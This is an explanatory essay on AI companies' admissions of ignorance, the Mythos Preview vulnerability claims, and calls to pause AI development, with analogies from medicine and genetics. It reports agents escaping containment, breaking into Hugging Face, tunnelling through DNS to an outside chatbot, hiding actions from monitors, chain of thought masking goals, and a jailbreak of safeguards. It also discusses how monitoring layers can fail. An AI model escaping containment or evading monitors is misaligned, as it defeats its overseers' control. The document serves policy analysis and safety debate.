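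It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than in the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a huge search, and a large enough search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it.

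In an update on 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave figures for its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 suspected vulnerabilities as high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. The model's ratings were therefore often too high, though the check still confirmed 1,094 serious vulnerabilities.

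Developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported. Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about the data and objected to Anthropic's "trust us" attitude in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic addressed this kind of doubt in the update itself, explaining that many reports were recent and that the volunteers who maintain open-source software were overloaded. Some of the volunteers had asked it to slow down. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models, but it's hard to be so sure either way without the missing data.

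### A test on curl

The best-documented outside check comes from curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, so someone else ran the scan. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg says curl's security team agreed with one, which it considered minor. He concludes the hype was "primarily marketing".

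curl was an unusually hard test. Its developers had already used other AI tools to find and fix two or three hundred bugs over the previous eight to ten months, so Mythos Preview was searching code from which the easier flaws had gone. However, plenty remained. In October Stenberg announced fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), including curl's first high-severity one since 2023. By November the project had confirmed 81 that year. Unless programmers introduced most of these after the May scan, Mythos Preview had missed a lot.

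In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that checks open-source software, sent curl a second batch. Anthropic does not seem to say exactly which model the service uses. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl team's verdict | Mythos Preview, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported | 5 | 45 |

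In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the team had recently tightened. Both figures are accurate, so a company could advertise the first while a critic quotes the second.

### What happened to the restriction

Anthropic said in its May update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, 18 days later, it released Mythos 5 to vetted organisations and released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to everyone.

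Within days the Trump administration put export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Masnick (2026) writes in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* that the cause was a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had alerted the government. By October Anthropic was offering its latest models to security professionals in three tiers of access.

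This sequence makes it harder to believe that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview purely for show, because someone quickly got past the safeguards on its successor. It also makes the company look hasty. Either its safeguards improved enormously in 18 days, or it was already working on better ones when it wrote the update and overestimated them.

### Hype: mystery makes a product sound powerful

Schneier and Stenberg accuse Anthropic of hype about one model, while other critics accuse the whole industry of using its own ignorance as a selling point. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote of AI that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". Altman was previewing GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale two days later as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

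In the reply to Guest and colleagues, Zakai compares two ways of admitting ignorance about AI. One is to describe AI models as "powerful digital minds" that even their creators cannot understand. The other is to say that language models are more capable and more widely used than before, "but we do not understand how they work". Zakai thinks sceptics are right to scoff at the first, while many scientists would accept the second. Deleting "powerful digital minds" from the first would remove the hype without changing the admission.

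### Mystification: "nobody understands it" can hide people's choices

Guest and colleagues accuse companies of making known mechanisms sound mysterious. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who criticized large language models in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, made a related complaint in 2023. They objected to talk of powerful digital minds because "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

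Saying that nobody understands AI systems can obscure what their developers do know, as GPT-2 shows. Nobody could say how its parameters produced a given sentence, but OpenAI knew how it had chosen the training text. It collected web pages from Reddit links that had received at least three "karma", or approval points, so the tastes of Reddit users helped determine what the model learned. Outsiders were ignorant of the resulting dataset because OpenAI decided to withhold it, not because neural networks are hard to understand.

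People also don't need interpretability research to find out who labels text for AI companies or what those workers are paid. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

Critics who call admissions of ignorance marketing are right that companies are responsible for their AI systems, but that doesn't show the ignorance is fake. People at OpenAI chose the rewards, ran the tests and approved the release of the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, even if nobody could trace the flattery through the network. A company that sells a product it knows it can't fully predict is, if anything, more responsible for the results.

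### Safety-washing: research as an excuse for business as usual

"Safety-washing" is a play on "greenwashing", where a company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. A 2025 *Behind the Curtain* column in Axios pointed out that Amodei called the lack of understanding a serious risk while Anthropic "keeps boasting of more powerful models". On this view, a research team that studies the danger mainly makes it respectable to keep building such models.

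Ren and colleagues gave the term a narrower, measurable meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024). They worried that developers could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. To check, they collected many models' scores on standard ability benchmarks and combined them into one number per model:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is how far the model scored above or below average on one benchmark. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, picks the weights *w* that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked the capability score.

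Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general ability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A developer could raise its score on such a test just by training a bigger model. Scores on tests of social bias were much less closely linked to ability, and on a test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models were more dangerous. A test that tracks ability is still useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users whatever the reason. But a rising score on such a test is poor evidence that safety research is working.

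The models in that study are now old, but two results from 2026 are also relevant. The experiment on warm chatbots changed how often models agreed with false beliefs while leaving their general knowledge mostly intact, so researchers can measure some safety problems separately from ability. Anthropic's researchers looked inside models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to have only hidden it. A developer using one of those methods could therefore have reported, in good faith, a better safety score that was wrong.

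### Regulatory capture: fear as a way to hold back rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting it. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

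New rules could plausibly burden small AI companies more than large ones. If they cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would lose half. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also argued that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Policies to maintain that lead would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

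The export controls in June hit Anthropic's own newest products. This suggests that frightening a government is a risky way to get favourable rules, though it does not prove that the company never wanted them. The accusers have interests too. Meta was giving away its models when LeCun spoke and had much to lose from strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, falsely told politicians that the problem of understanding models had been solved.

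### Signs that an admission is sincere

One sign that a claim is more than marketing is that people with nothing to sell also make it. Academics and many critics of the companies accept that nobody can explain most of what large models do. A government institute and Epoch AI both support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at writing exploits. Statements by Anthropic's partners are weaker evidence because the partners had free access to the model.

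Another sign that an admission is more than marketing is that the speaker gave something up by making it. A company risks little business by saying "we don't understand our models". Axios found in 2025 that none of the AI companies disputed this, so a customer who minded would have nowhere else to go. Anthropic gave up more by withholding Mythos Preview, since it went without general sales of its best model for about two months and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The $100 million of free use is harder to judge, because it presumably cost Anthropic less than the list price and introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later pay for.

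Checkable detail is perhaps the most useful sign of whether an admission is marketing. Altman's remark about consequences contained nothing that anyone could test. Carlini and colleagues described vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed, so outsiders could examine them. They also reported that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost under $50. They immediately warned, as an advertisement probably would not have, that this figure was misleading because the whole search had taken a thousand runs and nearly $20,000.

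### When a motive should lower trust

A company can profit from a true statement. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick wants to sell you a new one, but you can check by asking someone else to try picking it. The motive matters when you can't check, because it makes the statement less informative.

Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that its developer would announce the danger 90% of the time if it were real. If the developer would also announce it 80% of the time when it was not real, because such announcements attract customers, then hearing one should raise your estimate only to

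0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

or 53%. If the developer would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time, your estimate should rise to 90%. In neither case should the announcement make you think that the model is less dangerous than you thought before, which is the mistake people make when they dismiss a warning because it is good publicity.

How skeptical to be of a company therefore depends on what it is saying. People can believe that large models are poorly understood without trusting Anthropic. Its estimate of how many serious vulnerabilities remain among the unchecked reports on its list deserves more suspicion, because it depends on the 1,752 checked reports being typical of the rest, and Anthropic helped decide which to check first.

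## Calls to pause AI development for lack of understanding

When an AI company admits that it does not understand its models, some critics dismiss the admission as advertising, while others believe it and conclude that the company should stop building more powerful models. The call to stop has reached a wide public through an open letter of March 2023, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which two members of the US Congress announced in September 2026.

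### Where ignorance comes into each text

| | Open letter, 2023 | Statement, 2025 | Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should stop | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI development for now |
| When work could restart | After at least six months, once people can be confident that the risks are manageable | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | When a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models |

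The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The letter described a race to build "digital minds" that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". By early May, 27,565 people had signed it, including Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu, three research scientists at DeepMind, and Bengio and Russell, who later worked on the International AI Safety Report.

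The letter's signatories argued openly that companies should stop making more powerful AI systems for six months because nobody understands the systems. They wanted developers and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is a lot to do in that time. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. No leading company paused. Bender and Gebru were responding to this letter, which cites their own paper as evidence of AI's risks, when they complained about talk of powerful digital minds.

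The Future of Life Institute also organised the 2025 statement, which has 71,390 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

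The call contains no explicit reference to a lack of understanding, but it would keep the prohibition in place for as long as scientists are unsure. This would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to convince developers, to the developers, who would have to convince scientists. However, the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how much agreement would count as broad. The requirement for public support has little to do with ignorance, since people might reject a superintelligence that scientists understood perfectly, for example because it would take their jobs.

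*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announces the Act from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In it, Sanders argues that letting the leading AI firms carry on would be irresponsible because their heads admit they "do not fully understand the technology". The press release also cites earlier promises by three companies. OpenAI, for instance, had said it would "halt further development" if its models outgrew its ability to operate them safely.

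The Act's penalties go up to 20 years in prison for a person and forced dissolution for a company. Its definition of superintelligence is broad. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some current models qualify, in which case the permanent ban would cover much of what the temporary pause covers. Congress has not passed the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its likely support as unclear.

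None of these texts makes understanding AI systems the condition for resuming development. A regulator could finish writing its rules while models remained as poorly understood as they are now, and the Act's ban on superintelligence would stay in force even if researchers came to understand models fully.

### From "we do not understand it" to "we should stop"

In its simplest form, the argument from ignorance to a pause runs:

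1. Nobody understands frontier AI models well.
2. People cannot control what they do not understand.
3. Losing control of a powerful enough AI could be catastrophic.
4. Therefore developers should stop building more powerful AI until people understand it.

Most researchers would accept that nobody understands frontier models well, at least in the sense that nobody can guarantee what they will do. Guest and colleagues would reject that wording because they think engineers already understand neural networks. But they can't provide the guarantee that matters for control either.

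People can control some things they do not understand, contrary to a premise behind calls for a pause. A zookeeper can keep a tiger without understanding its brain, because the zookeeper understands the fence. Developers can similarly limit which files and networks a model can reach, watch what it does and switch it off. Anthropic argued along these lines in August 2026, saying that its safeguards prevent the sort of behaviour that might require a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That claim was optimistic, since Anthropic's own models had hacked real websites during tests.

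OpenAI published a more detailed version of the same reply on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company concedes that it cannot yet prevent harm during research through alignment alone, that is, by making models behave as their developers intend. At that stage it therefore relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff use a model for real work, the model can access the internet and the company's source code and internal messages, and OpenAI relies more on alignment. It reviews the model and the safeguards between stages. If one layer of protection fails, another should prevent the damage, reduce it or raise an alarm.

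Supporters of a pause can answer that an AI model, unlike a caged tiger, may understand how it is contained. Layers of safeguards back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model escapes from its container once in 1,000 runs and monitoring misses one escape in 100. An unnoticed escape then happens once in 100,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If monitoring misses half of the escapes, an unnoticed one happens once in 2,000 runs, which is 50 times as often.

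There is some evidence for this worry. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Much of OpenAI's monitoring also depends on reading a model's chain of thought, which does not always reflect the model's real goals, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says it designs its training to make models less likely to conceal their goals.

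A defensible version of the premise would therefore be that developers need to understand a few specific things, such as whether a model can get through its barriers or fool its monitors. That is much less than explaining every answer a model gives, but nobody has fully achieved it.

The warning that a loss of control could be catastrophic is hard to deny, mostly because it asserts only a possibility. The argument for a pause also requires that catastrophe be likely enough to justify stopping. Contributors to the International AI Safety Report disagree about how severe the risks are. Developers have already lost control of AI agents on a small scale, with bad but not catastrophic results. Opponents of the 2023 letter can point out that civilisation survived the training of models far more powerful than GPT-4, while signatories can reply that GPT-4's successors have broken into another company,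 which GPT-4 never did. Neither observation settles how dangerous a much more capable system would be.

### What a pause would cost

Even with its premises repaired, the argument depends on the assumption that a pause would reduce the danger by enough to outweigh its drawbacks. That assumption is hard to test, because if nobody can predict the next model's harms, nobody can predict its benefits either. For example, OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Few of the people who signed or opposed the 2023 letter could have had that in mind. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gives the same example as a reason for stricter controls, since its researchers sometimes use models in much larger groups than the public does.

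The signatories respond that a pause would let people keep the AI they already have. In 2023 they promised a long "AI summer" in which society could enjoy existing systems and adapt. The organisers of the 2025 statement likewise argue, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could help solve pressing problems. They object only to the rush towards superintelligence.

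Supporters of a pause could add that people can usually still get a benefit after a delay but cannot undo a catastrophe. This is a good reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but delay can also do harm, since people may die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure. The value of a delay depends on how likely these outcomes are and on what people would learn in the meantime, and neither can be determined from a lack of understanding alone.

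### Whether companies and countries would keep to it

A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. OpenAI itself makes this point, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). President Trump made a similar argument about countries in September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China.

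Yet several of the people who would have to stop say they would like to, if others did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites these remarks in support of another bill, which would place a moratorium on AI data centres.

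If the two men mean it, the problem is one of trust, and a little game theory shows how much trust they would need. Suppose that a company values a joint pause at 3, a race at 2, racing while its rival pauses at 2.5, and pausing while its rival races at 0. If *q* is the chance that the rival will really pause, the company does better by pausing when

3*q* > 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 0.8. Inspectors who could confirm that the rival had stopped would be enough to bring about a pause. But if the company valued racing alone at more than 3, it would race however sure it was of its rival, and only a penalty could stop it.

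The 2023 signatories asked for a pause that was "public and verifiable", with governments stepping in if companies would not agree. Sanders and Casar propose heavy domestic penalties, international agreements and export controls. Developers train leading models on huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, so inspectors could look for those. However, companies can also improve a finished model with better scaffolding or more computation per answer, which inspectors would miss if they monitored only training runs.

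AI companies that coordinate a voluntary pause risk antitrust claims, because competitors who agree to produce less normally break competition law, whatever their reasons. Altman has backed Amodei's call to slow down, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A pause ordered by Congress would not have this problem.

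### Whether researchers need stronger models to study

Another objection is that a pause would limit safety researchers to weaker models, when some problems appear only in more capable ones. Evaluation awareness, for example, became more common during 2025, and a researcher with only GPT-4 to study would have learned little about it. More capable models can also help with safety research. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models.

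Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that researchers still have plenty of work to do on the models they already have. Anthropic's researchers could not explain how even a small model from 2024 handled most prompts. The 2023 signatories wanted developers to refocus on making existing systems more interpretable and reliable.

The objection is stronger against a very long pause, because after several years researchers might have learned most of what they can about future models from today's. It is a particular problem for the 2025 statement, because scientists would have to agree that a superintelligence is safe without having one to examine. They could build slightly more capable models and check each one, but that would mean developing more powerful AI during the prohibition. The statement doesn't specify how far they could go.

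### OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026

Companies have since paused some of their own work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, on the latest models the company planned to release.

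The July incident was only one of the triggers. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. It did not know whether Astra had reached that level, but decided on 7 August that the possibility justified stricter monitoring. The company also lacked enough evidence that its newest models would behave as intended. Altman told an interviewer that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios.

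OpenAI spent the time on security engineering. It put stronger barriers around any software that ran code written by a model, and rearranged its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. Its monitoring had concentrated on the riskiest work, and it extended this to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol models used tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. Staff who receive an alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise stop the run. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

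Work resumed on each type of run once it met the new security standard. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested models and safeguards at a smaller scale. This was close to what the 2023 signatories recommended, although OpenAI chose it alone and for one run. On 3 September, Sanders and Casar complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour its promises. That was harsh on OpenAI, which had announced this pause 16 days earlier, but they were right that nothing obliged OpenAI to pause or any rival to join it.

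### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

The new arrangements soon failed. On 20 September a research model working on a search task found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the addresses behind website names, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and TechSpot describes how the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The August rules required staff to stop it within half an hour.

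OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the two events together, but OpenAI's incident report gives the DNS escape as the cause of the pause.

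After OpenAI found the gap, it looked for others by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several flaws that nobody at the company had known about, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. This supports the argument that capable models are useful for safety work, though OpenAI already had these models and did not need to train stronger ones.

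The company fixed the flaws and added blocks to two independent layers of its defences. It also abandoned training the model that had escaped and planned a new run with better alignment. It had promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI has since described a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system works even if a researcher's own program has no off switch, which addresses the most embarrassing part of the September failure. The 35 seconds do not include the time someone takes to decide to give the order.

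OpenAI itself decided to resume training. METR and Redwood Research had found flaws in a separate review earlier in the year, and Reuters reported in late October that they had not verified the company's repairs. Three days before training restarted, OpenAI had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so the company presumably restarted without one. The 2023 signatories had wanted outside experts to audit and oversee the safety rules.

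OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol during the pause, because stopping the training of future models does not stop the sale of finished ones. Customers would hardly have noticed the pause. A short pause therefore disrupts business less than its critics might fear, and is also less of a sacrifice than the announcement suggests.

Both pauses could end because OpenAI had asked fairly narrow questions, such as whether a model could reach the internet from a particular environment. Engineers can test that, fix what they find and test again without explaining how the model thinks. There is no such test for whether people understand a model, so a pause that depended on understanding might end when people lost patience, or never. Biologists also had narrower questions when they halted some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. But answering a narrow question can leave other problems unnoticed.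 OpenAI was satisfied with its defences in August, and was then unprepared for a different gap in September.

### Limiting the speed of progress

Since the summer, AI companies have preferred to talk about "pacing" development rather than pausing it. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. It wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, which is a much more definite requirement than understanding it.

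To judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and follows directly from the average loss in training:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Rivals could compare this number fairly easily if they all used the same text. But loss predicts specific abilities poorly, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they break into computers. OpenAI has not yet proposed where the threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

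The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would give the government a similar power by letting it require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. With such limits, officials would not have to decide when people understand enough to restart development, but they would need to measure how fast capabilities grow, and METR could not get a robust time horizon even for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. At this year's rate of one major model every 18 days, OpenAI and Anthropic would release about 30 more before then.

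## How medicine and genetics dealt with admitted ignorance

Doctors and biologists have also had to decide how to handle powerful techniques that nobody understood. People arguing about AI often cite drug approval and the voluntary halt to some genetic experiments in 1974. General anaesthesia, an older example, came into use before anyone could explain how it worked.

### Why surgeons accepted anaesthesia

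On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and a surgeon painlessly removed a tumour from the patient's neck, according to *Touch, light, wounding*. Other hospitals soon adopted ether, although nobody knew how it worked.

Researchers still cannot fully explain how general anaesthetics work. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the anaesthetics that dissolve best in olive oil are the most potent, which suggested that anaesthetics act on the fats in brain cells. This was the leading theory for decades, but *Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* describes evidence against it. For example, some anaesthetics come in mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in potency. Many researchers now think that anaesthetics act on proteins in nerve cells. According to *Therapeutic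 Values of General Anesthetics*, it is still unclear which of these proteins matter most.

Anaesthetists could manage with a doubtful theory because they decided how much gas to give by watching the patient, not by applying the theory. *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia* recounts that before anaesthesia, surgeons hurried because they feared that shock alone might kill the patient. Nobody needed a large trial to see the benefit of ether, because chance could not explain patients lying still through an amputation.

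Researchers later found a measure of dose that also required no theory. This measure, the minimum alveolar concentration, is the concentration of an anaesthetic gas in the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them. For sevoflurane, a common anaesthetic, it is about 2% in a middle-aged adult. *General Anesthetic Actions on GABAA Receptors* notes that it was the benchmark for almost 50 years, even though experts had not agreed on what defines the anaesthetised state.

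Anaesthetists also monitor breathing, pulse, blood pressure and blood oxygen throughout an operation, and can reduce the gas at the first sign of a problem. This practice took many years and many deaths to develop. In 1848, for instance, 15-year-old Hannah Greener died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed.

Long experience has revealed much less about the slow effects of anaesthetics. Studies conflict on whether they damage or protect the brain, including the developing brain. An anaesthetist can see within seconds that a child has stopped breathing, but cannot see a small effect on how the child learns years later.

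### Drug approval after thalidomide

Thalidomide showed how much damage a drug can do when its harm appears late. Companies sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The women usually felt fine, but the drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

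Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. About 20,000 Americans received it anyway in an unregulated trial, and the FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed babies in the United States.

American law already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it. Companies now also had to prove that the drug worked, using well-controlled studies by qualified experts, but they did not have to explain how it worked.

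*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the drug trials that developed under this system. A company tests a drug on animals, then in Phase I on people without the disease, to look for basic toxicity. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients. Each stage limits how many people are at risk while researchers still know little.

The later trials can test a drug without anyone knowing how it works because they compare groups. If researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, the groups should differ only by chance in age, diet, genes and everything else. When many more people recover in one group than chance would explain, the drug must be the cause. About half of the drugs that reach Phase III fail there, even though their makers had reasons to expect success.

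The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it harms embryos until 2010.

Trials before approval are usually too small and short to reveal rare or delayed harms, so regulators also ask for studies afterwards. Companies are slow to provide them. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do such studies five years later.

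The approval system also increased understanding. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. On this view, a government can regulate something before it is understood, because regulation can help produce that understanding.

### Heart drugs that worked as intended and killed patients

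People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, on the plausible reasoning that this would prevent sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987 at 27 medical centres, tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, to see whether the extra beats decreased. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and in 1,727 of them (75%) at least one of the drugs had reduced the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, in which researchers randomly assigned them to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

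The trial's safety board looked at the results on 11 April and found, "to its surprise", that encainide and flecainide were killing people, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gave these figures after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
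| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or roughly one extra death for every 22 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial and continued with moricizine, which had similarly bad results.

Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that earlier data on more than 3,000 patients taking the two drugs had given no indication of the danger. A doctor whose patient died after a heart attack would have blamed the heart disease. Only a comparison with similar patients on a placebo could show the excess deaths.

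Philosophers disagree about the lesson. The usual one is that doctors should trust trials more than their understanding of a mechanism. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) discusses Bennett Holman's different account, in which the drug companies' influence on the approval process was to blame. The FDA and the companies held a conference to decide whether a trial had to show fewer deaths or only fewer extra heartbeats. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had company support, and most speakers favoured counting heartbeats, which was cheaper. The FDA accepted this, although several of its staff acknowledged that it did not guarantee a benefit to patients.

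If Holman is right, experts had already doubted the mechanism, and the approval process made it look more certain than it was. Either way, the drugs had passed the regulator's tests and failed only when someone measured the outcome that patients cared about.

The trial's result was also limited to people who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended it to other heart conditions. A trial can show that drugs are dangerous for the kind of patient it includes, even if no one can explain why. To draw conclusions about other patients, doctors need another trial or some understanding of why the drugs were dangerous.

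### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was studying ways to combine DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. He lectured on this at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes him recalling that about eighty people sat up until midnight, drinking beer and discussing the hazards. One fear was that a common gut bacterium carrying tumour genes might escape from a laboratory and give people cancer.

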